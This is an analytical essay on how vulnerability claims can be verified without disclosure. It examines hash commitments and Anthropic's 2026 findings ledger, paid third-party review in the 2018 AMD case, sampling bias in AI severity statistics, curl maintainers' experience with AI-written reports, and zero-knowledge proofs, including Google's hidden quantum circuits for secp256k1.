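### What a matching hash leaves open

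In a security announcement, a matching hash supports only the claim that the author had the hashed files by a given date. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that a commitment proves nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". They could also contain a mistaken report, or a real flaw copied from someone else. Once the author releases the files, experts can test the flaw as usual, and the hash adds evidence that the author didn't write the report after the commitment date.

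Authors can put any date next to a hash on a website they control, so the date is credible only if someone else saw the hash at the time, for example in a newspaper or in the archive of a public mailing list. The date of the April hashes is fairly credible because they appeared in a widely read post on 7 April, and many people are likely to have copies of it. Anthropic edited the post two days later and stated in a note that it had only updated the list of authors. Anyone with an earlier copy can confirm that the hashes stayed the same.

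A hash also does not identify its author. If a rival copies c and posts it elsewhere, readers cannot tell who has the document until someone opens the commitment. Authors can guard against this by including their name in m.

An author can also mislead readers by choosing which commitments to open. Someone with no special ability could write 100 guesses, each claiming a particular kind of flaw in a particular program, and publish a separate hash of each on 1 January. If other people find flaws that match ten of the guesses over the following year, the author can open those ten and say nothing about the rest. The ten hashes will match, and the documents will date from January. A reader who sees only these ten will conclude that the author is remarkably good at finding flaws, when the true success rate is 10%.

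Committing to many guesses and revealing only the correct ones is much harder if the author keeps all the hashes in a single public list and never removes any. If only ten of 100 entries have been opened, readers can ask about the other 90. A deadline for opening each entry also helps, because an entry that is still sealed after its date counts against the author. But readers cannot tell from the list whether the author keeps a second one elsewhere or has committed to other guesses under another name.

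Vague documents also weaken hash commitments. A sealed note saying that a large program "mishandles memory" would match dozens of later discoveries, so its hash would bind the author to almost nothing. Readers cannot judge how informative the note is until the author releases it.

### The fifteen hashes of April 2026

The April post included 15 SHA-3-224 hashes, seven of reports and eight of proofs of concept. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the underlying document once disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after reporting the flaw to the affected party. If it had reported every flaw by the day of the post, the last deadline would have been 20 August. But Anthropic did not give the reporting dates and described some flaws as still at various stages of reporting, so readers could not calculate the exact deadlines.

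Several flaws that have since become public fit the descriptions in the post. The matches below are inferences from those descriptions and from the list of public records on Anthropic's dashboard.

| Described in April | Hashes | Public flaw that may match |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit chains for web browsers | 2 | No clear match |
| Flaw in a virtual machine monitor | 1 | Firecracker, CVE-2026-5747 |
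| FreeBSD privilege escalation | 2 | CVE-2026-5398 and CVE-2026-6386, listed as one finding |
| Linux privilege escalation | 4 | CVE-2026-31554 and CVE-2026-43074 |
| Lock screen bypass on a smartphone | 1 | No clear match |
| Remote attack that crashes an operating system | 1 | No clear match |
| Flaws in cryptography libraries | 3 | Botan, CVE-2026-34580, or wolfSSL, CVE-2026-5194, for one of the three |
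| Linux kernel logic bug | 1 | No clear match |

Anthropic described a flaw that let a guest system write outside its allotted memory on the host machine. This is plausibly the flaw in the dashboard's entry for Firecracker, which describes a similar one. AWS (2026) thanked Anthropic for reporting the Firecracker flaw and fixed it in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1.

The cryptography flaw is harder to identify. The post described a critical flaw that let attackers bypass certificate checks and had become public that morning. Botan and wolfSSL, two libraries that programs use for encrypted connections, both had a flaw of this kind. Anthropic dates the Botan patch to 6 April, the day before the post, and the wolfSSL patch to 8 April, the day after. Only the wolfSSL flaw is rated critical, which makes it the slightly more likely match. Anyone could quickly check which flaw was meant if Anthropic published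 the document behind the hash.

Readers need the exact file that Anthropic hashed in April to check an April hash, so publishing details of the same flaw elsewhere does not open it. The dashboard uses a different hash function on a different kind of document. A plain-text copy of the post, dated 17 July 2026, still contains all 15 hashes and shows no sign that Anthropic had opened any, though such a copy would not preserve links. How many it has opened since then is unconfirmed. July was also too early to call the promise broken, because even for the Botan and wolfSSL flaws, which Anthropic reported in the last week of March, the outer limit fell on 8 or 9 August.

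### The ledger

On 22 May, Anthropic announced a disclosure dashboard with a running ledger of SHA-3-512 hashes, one for each finding. It had previously published a handful of hashes in a blog post. Anthropic wrote that the ledger allowed a finding's existence and commitment date to "be proved without revealing its content". This overstates what a hash can do, for the reasons Anthropic itself had given in its April footnote.

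Anthropic's later wording is more careful. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, and Anthropic described them as commitments against which readers could check the details it published later. It also explained that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. The dates are therefore the company's own claims, and the hashes do not confirm them.

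Each hash is computed from a JSON document, a plain-text list of named fields. It holds the finding's identifier, project, title and type of bug, the version and location of the affected code, the times of creation and discovery, and severity ratings from the model and the outside security firm. It can also include a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw. Extra spaces or a different field order would change the hash, so Anthropic sorts the fields alphabetically and removes the white space between them.

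The record includes only a separate hash of the proof of concept, the file that triggers the flaw. This is a sensible design because Anthropic can publish the written report while withholding that file. If it later releases the file, readers can check it against its hash too.

Anthropic reveals the details of an entry in stages. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the public sees only the hash and the commitment date. After Anthropic sends the report, the entry also shows the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic adds the identifier, the project and the type of bug, and usually publishes a page called a finding card, which contains the report and the JSON document.

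Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. If it retracts a finding, learns that the issue was already known, or edits the details so that the hash changes, it marks the old entry as withdrawn. If two of its findings turn out to be the same bug, it marks one as a duplicate. These rules address the problem of the 100 guesses, because the wrong guesses would stay on the list.

Hash commitments can hide wrong guesses, because when Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees the hash and the date but never the document. Ninety wrong guesses could therefore appear as 90 withdrawn entries with no explanation. Readers would still notice an unusually high share of withdrawals, so that share deserves as much attention as the number of successes. A large number of withdrawals can also have innocent causes. In its November update, Anthropic reported that three of its totals had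 fallen since October because many findings had turned out to duplicate others.

The ledger also leaves out most of the candidates the models flag, because it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, along with withdrawn and duplicate ones. This does not weaken the evidence for any particular entry, but it means nobody can use the ledger to work out how often the models are right.

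Outsiders have to keep copies if they want to enforce the promise never to remove anything. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing a single checksum, itself a SHA-3-512 hash, for each dated version of the dashboard's data. Anyone who saved the checksum from 2 November can tell whether the company later altered that version. The protection would be stronger if each version also contained the previous version's checksum, because changing an old version would invalidate every later checksum.

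On 23 May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle told the oss-security mailing list about Anthropic's newly launched dashboard and noted that it listed 1,611 entries. The message is in a public archive that Anthropic does not control, so it is good evidence that a list of about that size existed on that day. A one-line checksum of the list would have been enough to date every entry, but Coopersmith did not include one or copy the hashes, so the message is not evidence of which findings were on the list.

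### Checking published cards

A reader can test a card that Anthropic has opened by recomputing the hash, but learns more by asking what the sealed document contained and when the public could first have seen the hash.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) concerns a flaw in how wolfSSL checks one type of digital signature. The library failed to reject a signature whose two main numbers were both zero, so an attacker could forge a signature for any message and any signer. To check the commitment, a reader downloads the JSON document, checks that it is in the standard form, and computes its SHA-3-512 hash. The hash should begin with e4b9aa3b and end with 394f2bcd.

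The document has 15 fields, and seven of them are empty:

| Part of the record | What Anthropic sealed |
|---|---|
| Project and type of bug | wolfSSL, a way around signature checks |
| Title | One line naming the forgery and the zero values |
| Severity | High, according to both the model and the outside firm |
| Creation time | 29 March 2026, 20:42 UTC |
| Description, technical details, steps to reproduce | Empty |
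| Location and version of the code | Empty |
| Discovery time | Empty |
| Hash of a proof of concept | Empty |

The card also has a long technical analysis under the words "sealed at approval", but this hash does not cover it, whatever that phrase refers to. According to the card, Anthropic committed to the finding on 5 April and the patch came out on 7 May. The analysis describes the patch, so at least part of it must have been written after the commitment. A matching hash would confirm nothing of substance beyond the title and the ratings. Here the title is specific enough to identify the flaw, so a match would still have been useful evidence if the public had seen the hash in time.

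There is no sign that the hash was public before the finding was. Anthropic lists the finding as revealed on 20 May, two days before it announced the dashboard. Readers at the launch would have found the hash and the document together, and a hash published with its document does not prove that the document existed earlier. The same applies to any other finding already revealed when the dashboard launched.

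Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), another of the cards revealed on 20 May, covers a weakness in wolfSSL's encryption. The sealed description is one sentence and gives neither the flaw's location nor steps to reproduce it. Anthropic dates the commitment, the report to the maintainer and the patch to 7 May. Even if a witness had seen the hash that day, it would have shown only that Anthropic knew of the flaw at about the time the fix became public.

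Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026) contains a full sealed report on the Botan flaw, including the faulty lines of code, an explanation of the attack and commands for repeating it. When Botan checked whether it trusted a certificate, it compared only the name and a key label, both of which an attacker can copy. Anyone could therefore forge a certificate that Botan would accept for any website. The report is specific enough to bind Anthropic to a real and serious claim.

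Anthropic gives the commitment date as 28 March, but the sealed document lists its own creation time as 14 May, 47 days later. Nobody can hash a document before it exists, so the hash cannot date from March and must be later than the patch of 6 April. Anthropic's later note about commitment dates explains the mismatch, and nothing suggests that the company meant to mislead anyone, since it published both dates on the same card. There is good evidence of early discovery, but it comes from Botan's maintainer, who acknowledged the report on 27 March, according to the card.

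Outsiders cannot check the hash commitment for Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), which covers the critical wolfSSL flaw from early April. The company published its analysis on 2 June but withheld the hashed JSON document because it mentions other findings that are still private. The document was still unavailable on 1 December, almost eight months after the patch. The reason is legitimate, but the case shows the drawback of committing to a whole document with one hash. If Anthropic had hashed each field separately, using a different random value for each, it could have revealed most of the record and withheld only the passage about other flaws.

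### VulnCheck's audit and what came after

Garrity made the first serious outside inspection of the ledger for VulnCheck in June, nearly three weeks after its launch. The ledger had 27 revealed findings, the same number as on the first day. Another ten had passed the 90-day deadline but were still sealed, and 168 more would reach it within the next 30 days. Garrity called the ledger a meaningful first step, but thought the next month would show whether Anthropic meant to maintain it.

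The open entries also had gaps. CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw and the only one for which the April post gave a CVE number, did not appear on the ledger. Only 14 of the 27 revealed findings listed a CVE number, although according to Garrity all of them had one.

Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. On 2 November, its dashboard included the missing FreeBSD flaw, and its public advisories covered 98 different findings, more than three times the June figure for revealed findings but only 1.3% of the ledger's entries. Some revealed findings may have no advisory, so the total revealed could be higher.

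It is less clear what happened to the 178 findings that Garrity had flagged as overdue or nearly due. By November, all of them would have passed the 90-day deadline, even with a 14-day extension and another 45 days after a patch. If Anthropic had opened every one, there would have been at least 205 open entries, including the original 27. The advisories account for fewer than half of these. The others may have been fixed without an advisory, or Anthropic may have withdrawn them, marked them as duplicates or used one of the exceptions in its policy. These figures are therefore not enough to determine whether the company kept its word.

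Anthropic says it revealed both the Botan flaw and the critical wolfSSL flaw on 2 June, during a period when Garrity saw no additions to the ledger. Garrity may have missed them, or the website may have lagged behind the company's records. A saved copy of the ledger from that week would resolve the discrepancy.

Another change since June shows why old entries need to stay visible. Garrity linked to a flaw in Ghost, a publishing program, under the identifier ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR. In November the dashboard listed the same CVE number under a different identifier, ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. Anthropic may have found the flaw twice and merged the findings, which its rules allow. Those rules also require the first entry to stay on the ledger with a note of what happened to it, so readers can check whether Anthropic followed them.

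Even a careful auditor would struggle to reproduce Garrity's count of overdue findings exactly. In November, a sealed entry listed the date Anthropic committed to the finding and, once the company had sent its report, the date it discovered the flaw. It did not list the date Anthropic sent the report, from which the deadline is counted. Adding that date would tell attackers almost nothing and would let anyone see which entries were late.

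## Outside reviewers and checked samples

A matching hash shows that a report existed, but not that it is correct. Checking that requires someone to read the report and run the proof of concept. If the public cannot do this yet, the author can ask an outsider, usually a security firm, to do it in private. The reviewer agrees to keep the details secret, receives all the evidence, tries to repeat the result on its own machines and publishes only a verdict. This gives readers an opinion from someone other than the finder and the maintainer, which is most valuable when the vendor is silent or denies the flaw.

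Readers still have to trust the reviewer, and how much they should depends on the terms of the review. A paid firm that hopes for more work has a reason to please its client. Payment doesn't make the verdict worthless, since a proper check can take days of expert time and few firms will do that for free. How the cases are chosen matters at least as much as payment. An author with ten good reports and 1,000 doubtful ones can send only the ten, and an honest reviewer will confirm them all.

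A verdict should also state what the reviewer tested, because "the code worked on this processor" is a much narrower claim than "this flaw is critical". Readers need to know whether the reviewer was free to disagree in public, because an author who can suppress unfavourable verdicts could hire five firms and announce only the two that agreed.

### The AMD flaws of 2018

CTS Labs, a new Israeli security company, relied on such a review in March 2018, when it announced 13 flaws in AMD processors and chipsets. It had told AMD about them less than 24 hours earlier. The announcement described what an attacker could do with each flaw but left out the technical details.

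Ilia Luk-Zilberman, the company's chief technology officer, defended this approach in an open letter, *Response to the amdflaws publication*. He objected that the usual waiting period lets the vendor decide whether customers hear about the danger. He proposed that researchers instead tell the vendor and the public on the same day and withhold the details until a fix exists. Luk-Zilberman admitted that this left a "huge problem" of how to convince anyone without the details. To address this, the company had a third party validate the findings.

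CTS Labs sent the third party, Trail of Bits, a technical description, a working exploit and step-by-step instructions for each flaw. The company's executives told Cutress (2018), in *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs*, that Trail of Bits had reproduced all 13 results in four or five days without talking to them. If that is right, it strengthens the review, because a reviewer who needs the author's help may end up watching a demonstration instead of checking the claim.

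Trail of Bits described the terms of its review in *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018). CTS Labs hired the firm at its standard rates, and Cutress, citing Reuters, put the fee at $16,000. Trail of Bits confirmed that the code worked as described on the hardware it tested, and left it to AMD to determine the full impact. It took no part in the research or the announcement, and had advised CTS Labs to report the flaws through a CERT, a coordinating body like CERT/CC.

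Readers had good reason to ask about financial motives. CTS Labs warned in a disclaimer that it might have an economic interest in the companies it reported on. About an hour after the announcement, Viceroy Research, a firm known for betting on falling share prices, published 25 pages arguing that AMD's stock was worth nothing. Viceroy had received the CTS report in advance. According to SearchSecurity's *Leaked report on AMD chip flaws raises ethical disclosure questions*, CTS Labs denied that Viceroy was a client and said it had sent the report only to Trail of Bits and the vendors. Dan Guido, who founded Trail of Bits, denied leaking it and said he held no position in AMD stock and had not known CTS Labs would publish so soon.

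Trail of Bits was less alarmed by the flaws than CTS Labs, the client that paid for its review. It pointed out that every attack required administrator access to the computer, and it saw no immediate risk for most users. It thought most attackers could not build a usable tool even with the full details. CTS Labs executives were still defending their description of the flaws as about as bad as security problems get. Trail of Bits was evidently free to contradict its client in public, which makes the rest of its verdict more credible.

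The security firm Check Point, which had no relationship with CTS Labs and took no payment, also confirmed two of the flaws but thought CTS Labs had misrepresented the threat, as SecurityWeek reported in *AMD Chip Flaws Confirmed by More Researchers*. On 20 March AMD confirmed the findings too. In a statement that Cutress (2018) reproduced in *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits*, AMD stressed that attackers would need administrator access and promised fixes within weeks, whereas CTS Labs had predicted many months.

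Luk-Zilberman later wrote that five validators would have been better than one. Five might have ended the early doubts about whether the flaws existed. But much of the argument was about how dangerous the flaws were and why CTS Labs had given AMD only one day's notice, and having more firms run the same code could not have settled those questions.

### From 198 reports to thousands

A firm can run 13 exploits in a week, but not several thousand, so an author who claims thousands of flaws has to have a sample checked and extrapolate from it. Anthropic did this in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the company had found thousands of additional flaws of high or critical severity and had hired security contractors to check reports by hand. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues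 calculated that if these results held for the remaining findings, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

Suppose first that the 198 reports were a random sample. The 95% margin of error for a proportion p from n reports is roughly ±1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), which is about 4.4 percentage points for p = 0.89 and n = 198. The Wilson method, which works better for proportions close to 100%, gives a 95% interval of about 84% to 93%. If we drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The total number of findings hardly affects the width of the interval, so we could learn a good deal about 5,000 or 50,000 findings from 198 reports.

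But the calculation only works if every finding had the same chance of selection, and Anthropic sent the most severe bugs to its reviewers first. In a hypothetical set of 6,000 findings, 1,000 are clear-cut and 5,000 are ambiguous. Reviewers agree with the model on 89% of the clear-cut findings and 60% of the ambiguous ones, so the overall rate is 65%. If the company takes its 198 reports from the clear-cut group, it will get a figure near 89% and an interval far from the true 65%. Checking another 500 reports from the same group would in a way make things worse, because the interval would narrow around the wrong number.

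Selection could also have pushed the figure down. If a model's ratings contain random errors, its highest ratings will include a disproportionate share of overestimates, and a reviewer can only move a critical rating downwards. So subtracting a few points from the 89% won't correct it. Reports from the same few projects could also weaken the figure, because they tend to resemble one another and carry less information than reports from separate projects. Reviewers who see the model's rating before giving their own may also drift towards it.

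In Anthropic's May figures, reviewers upheld the rating for only 62.4% of 1,752 findings initially rated high or critical. This is a fairly direct test of whether the April agreement carried over. If it had, reviewers should have confirmed at least 89%, since a finding stays high or critical when a reviewer matches its rating exactly. Leaving out the findings that were not real flaws raises the figure only to 69%. The selection of cases probably explains much of the gap, though the reviewers may also have become stricter.

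A better sample would take little extra work. Anthropic's hash ledger already commits it to a list of findings, so the company could use the numbers from a later public lottery to pick 200 entries, then publish the reviewers' verdicts on all of them without having to reveal any technical details. The resulting 95% interval would be valid, but only for entries on the ledger, which leaves out most of what the models flag.

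### Candidates, confirmations and patches

Anthropic has since published counts for each stage of its process. These were the main ones on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Count | What the count supports |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | The models produced this many distinct crashes or suspected flaws |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside firms examined 17% of the candidates |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firms judged 94.2% of those to be real |
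| Reported | 5,087 | Anthropic sent this many to maintainers |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers released a fix after receiving the report |

As a measure of how often the models are right, the 94.2% has the same limitation as the April figure. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings, so the rate cannot be applied to the 31,590 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed. The rate also includes "won't fix" findings, where the bug is real but the maintainer is unlikely to act, perhaps because the faulty code rarely runs.

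Duplicates also count as confirmed. Anthropic says it includes them because it depends on the firms for this number and often learns only later that someone had already reported a bug. Counting them is a sensible way to measure whether the model can recognise a flaw, but it makes 6,009 a poor estimate of the number of separate new flaws.

Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reported findings had been through outside review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 (63%) directly to maintainers and warns that they may contain false positives. In April, Carlini and colleagues said that contractors validated every report before it went out, and promised to announce any relaxation of this rule in advance. In May, Anthropic explained that it sometimes skipped this check at maintainers' request and had sent 1,129 reports this way. Maintainers are entitled to ask for raw findings if they want them quickly, but readers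 cannot assume that an outside expert has confirmed a typical report from Anthropic.

Anthropic also pays the firms, decides which findings they see, and publishes their verdicts as totals and ratings on its own website. But it has published results that made its model look worse, including the 62.4%, and its ledger lists each firm's severity rating beside the model's, so readers can see where the two disagree.

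Patches are stronger evidence because they come from maintainers, who have to do the work themselves and receive no payment from Anthropic for their verdict. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed findings, but a lagging one.

Patches lag well behind reports. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6%. By November the share had risen to 12%, held down by the new reports the company kept adding. But even if all 629 patches known by then were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those earlier reports. The true share could be somewhat higher if Anthropic has since removed many of the early reports as duplicates.

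In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: many reports were still recent, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the volume of reports was overloading them. The first reason is now much weaker for the early reports. The other two are still plausible, so a missing patch is weak evidence about whether a particular flaw is real.

### The dispute over the headline number

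Critics focused on the gap between the thousands of flaws announced and the few that anyone could inspect. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected in April that the claim rested on just 198 manual reviews. It also noted that some of the bugs would be very hard to exploit, and that withholding the details made their importance difficult to judge. The last point is fair, but the real weakness was how the sample was chosen. A random sample of 198 would have been adequate, and making the sample ten times larger without changing how it was chosen would not have fixed the problem.

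Anthropic's May figures support its headline claim of "thousands" better than its April arithmetic did. By May, the model had rated 6,202 findings in open-source projects as high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% confirmation rate to all of them and projected that nearly 3,900 deserved the rating. This again assumes that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones. But reviewers had already confirmed 1,094, so the total would pass 2,000 if only about one in five of the 4,450 unreviewed findings were also confirmed. The claim was therefore probably true by the reviewers' standard, although Anthropic's initial evidence for it was weak.

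Maintainers apply a different standard. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared findings that both the model and a maintainer had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, and the findings they have rated are not a random sample either. Still, both the firms' and the maintainers' ratings indicate that the model exaggerates severity by a wide margin.

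It is hard to find out why, because the ledger gives only the final ratings. Garrity complained in June, and again about three months later, that Anthropic had left out the metrics of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). This widely used method builds a score from separate judgements, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and what access they need beforehand. With those judgements, a reader could see, for example, that the model's rating treated an attack as open to anyone when it needs an administrator's password. Much of the disagreement over AMD was about this point. Publishing the metrics for findings that are already public would reveal nothing new to attackers.

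Garrity also doubted Anthropic's true-positive rate, then 91.4%, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This argument is weaker, because Anthropic's rate includes duplicates by definition and Anthropic can withdraw an entry merely because it has edited the text. Garrity made a stronger point about the dashboard, which gave 421 patched findings while the ledger showed 202 as fixed. This discrepancy matters because readers who cannot see the underlying reports have little except such totals by which to judge the claims.

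The best support for a large bug count comes from organisations that searched their own code. According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which it rated high or critical. Cloudflare was a partner in Anthropic's project, and Anthropic lists Mozilla as an external tester of the model. But neither company gains much by inventing faults in its own products, and both could examine every bug in full.

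### Why maintainers want a working demonstration

Maintainers can see all the evidence in a report, but they have to spend time checking it, and a false report can take as long as a true one. In January 2024 Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, complained that AI-written reports had begun to look convincing. More convincing false reports took longer to discard, and ITPro quoted him as saying that a person has to look at every report. The project eventually ended the bug bounty it had run since 2019. In the announcement, which LWN quoted in *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program*, he also described reporters who twisted whatever they found into a critical vulnerability. His rule for them was never to report a flaw that they did not understand and could not reproduce.

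Anthropic similarly requires people who report flaws in its own systems to validate each finding and supply a working proof of concept. The company may close theoretical reports and false positives written by AI.

A demonstration is most convincing for memory errors, because a standard tool, Address Sanitizer, detects when a program accesses memory it should not. Carlini and colleagues reported that all 112 Firefox memory errors Anthropic sent to Mozilla were real. Other flaws have no automatic test, and whether they count as flaws depends on what the software is meant to do.

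In May 2026, the curl team received its first report from Mythos. Someone with access to the model had run it on curl's code and sent the team a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se, the team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives that described limitations already covered in curl's documentation. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", but added that AI tools in general were now far better at finding flaws than older analysers.

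By then curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and the reports had improved. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, also on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg wrote that reports of invented flaws had practically disappeared since the spring, and that AI tools often supply a good reproducer, which used to be hard for reporters to write. A working demonstration is still good evidence that a bug exists, but now that it takes only a prompt or two, it no longer suggests the reporter has thought about whether the bug matters. Many of the new reports concern strange combinations of options that no real program is likely to use.

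On 5 November 2026 curl received 45 reported vulnerabilities at once from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. They came with reproducers, and the service had rated 44 of them low and one medium. The curl team reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created a vulnerability | 1 |

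The service found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), which is close to the rates that Anthropic reports for its outside reviewers, but only five cases (11%) were vulnerabilities by curl's standard. Curl is not typical, since people have checked its code unusually thoroughly and the team had recently raised its bar for low-severity flaws. Most of the findings were also rated low, so they don't test the severe ones behind Anthropic's headline. Still, the results show that "confirmed as real" can mean very different things to a reviewer and a maintainer.

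The same batch shows a limit of counting patches, since Curl's developers fix ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. When Stenberg wrote, 11 of the reported bugs were still unfixed. That suggests about 30 fixes, at most five of them for vulnerabilities.

Outsiders can check the team's verdicts on these 45 reports. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to file flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker, where anyone can read the report and dispute the rating. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before a fix is released, which is why curl still takes reports of high and critical flaws privately.

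## Zero-knowledge proofs of an attack

Trail of Bits could vouch for the AMD flaws only because CTS Labs had sent it everything, and each reviewer who sees the evidence might leak it. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Anyone can check one without seeing the withheld evidence, so it can replace part of a reviewer's work.

At the end of March 2026, Google's quantum computing team used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with far fewer computing resources. Within about two months, a security researcher had forged a proof of a better result, and an academic had published circuits much like the ones Google was withholding.

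### What the proof adds to a hash

In the 1500s, mathematicians sometimes showed that they could solve a type of equation by beating a rival in a public contest, where they gave answers but kept their methods secret. These contests were convincing because the rival chose the problems, so someone without a method would soon fail. The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, mentions them as a precedent for Google's announcement.

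Cryptographers developed zero-knowledge proofs in the mid-1980s. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* describes the original form as a conversation in which the person with the secret answers a series of challenges, and the other person grows more confident with each answer. Many newer systems replace the conversation with a single short file that anyone can check.

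Unlike a hash commitment alone, a zero-knowledge proof can show that the hidden file passes a test. The prover shows that they know a file with a given hash and that a public program accepts it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives a toy example in which a program adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. The proof shows that somebody ran the program on two numbers and got 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

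The hash is not strictly necessary for this, but it lets readers check later that a published file is the one that passed the test. One of Aaronson's readers objected that Google's hash could be the hash of anything. Craig Gidney, who co-wrote the Google paper, replied that the proof ties the hash to the circuit that passed.

The method works only for statements that a program can test. A program can check whether an input makes other software crash, so a proof can show that a flaw exists and, to some extent, what an attacker gains from it. Proofs can also cover other computations. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes proofs that a particular AI model produced a given response. Claims about events are much harder to prove. A program can confirm that a log file describes an attack, but not that the attack happened or that the log is genuine,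 so a proof does little to support claims that someone is using a flaw or that a named actor is responsible. A proof also cannot show that a flaw is new.

### Proving that a program is exploitable

Matthew Green and colleagues applied the idea to software in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (2023). They proved statements of the form "I know an input that makes this program, running on this processor, do something it should not". Their system worked on compiled programs for the MSP430, a small processor common in embedded devices, and they tested it on exercises from the hacking game Microcorruption.

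Such proofs require a lot of computation because the prover has to account for every step the processor takes, and large programs take many steps. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) made the method practical for some widely used software. It presents proofs of exploits for old versions of FFmpeg and OpenSSL, including one for Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that let attackers read private data from a server's memory.

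Heartbleed was difficult to express as a test because the server sends a normal-looking reply containing someone else's data instead of crashing. Cuéllar and colleagues therefore had to define a leak precisely, which they did by labelling stored data.

The system also gives up some secrecy to achieve part of its savings. It simplifies the program in advance using public information, and it reveals something about which sections of code run during the exploit. This is harmless if the flaw is already public, but if it is unpatched, the leak could show attackers where to look, which might be most of the work of finding the flaw in a program as large as FFmpeg.

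The flaws used in these demonstrations were already public. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) wrote that the same was true of earlier work in general, and set out to use a zero-knowledge proof for an attack that nobody outside their team had seen.

### Google's hidden circuits

The owner of a bitcoin holds a private key, a very large secret number k. The matching public key is a point on an elliptic curve, which the owner's software computes by adding together k copies of a fixed starting point. Shortcuts make this fast, but there is no known way for an ordinary computer to recover k from the public key in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm. Most of the algorithm's computation consists of adding points on the curve, and Google's team had found a way to do this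 with fewer computing resources on secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use.

Their method is a quantum circuit, a fixed sequence of elementary operations. The two measures of the resources it needs are the number of logical qubits and the number of Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are reliable units of quantum memory that engineers hope to build, each from hundreds of error-prone physical qubits. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and the number of these gates largely determines how long the algorithm takes.

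Babbush and colleagues claimed to have two circuits. One needs at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The other needs more memory but less time, with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. The gate counts are averages over the test runs, because some gates run only under certain conditions.

The proof covers a single addition of points, and the cost of a full attack follows from a published method. Shor's algorithm works here with two 256-bit numbers, which it can process 16 bits at a time. This gives 32 additions, and known shortcuts remove four of them. Each of the remaining 28 also needs table lookups that cost 3 × 2^16, or 196,608, Toffoli gates. The total for the low-qubit circuit is therefore

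28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million gates,

with 16 extra qubits, which makes 1,191. Babbush and colleagues give the limits as 90 million gates and 1,200 qubits. For the other circuit, the same sum gives 64 million gates and 1,441 qubits, within their stated limits of 70 million and 1,450.

The most alarming figures depend on hardware that does not exist. At 15 microseconds per gate, 70 million gates would take about 18 minutes. Half the computation is the same for every target, so an attacker could finish it in advance and then need only about nine minutes to break a newly revealed key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so the attacker might be able to redirect one before it was recorded.

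| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Google has circuits of the stated size that add points correctly on most inputs | The zero-knowledge proof |
| A full attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates, or 1,450 and 70 million | The proof, combined with published methods for the rest of the algorithm |
| The attack would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits | Assumptions about error rates and layout |
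| It could take about nine minutes | Assumptions about the speed of the hardware |

Three days after the paper appeared, the cryptography firm Symbolic Software drew similar distinctions in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* (2026), which called the result a strong signal but not conclusive evidence. The firm still told its clients to design new systems to resist quantum computers. The clients could make that decision without seeing the circuits, since changing too early would waste some money and changing too late could permanently expose their secrets.

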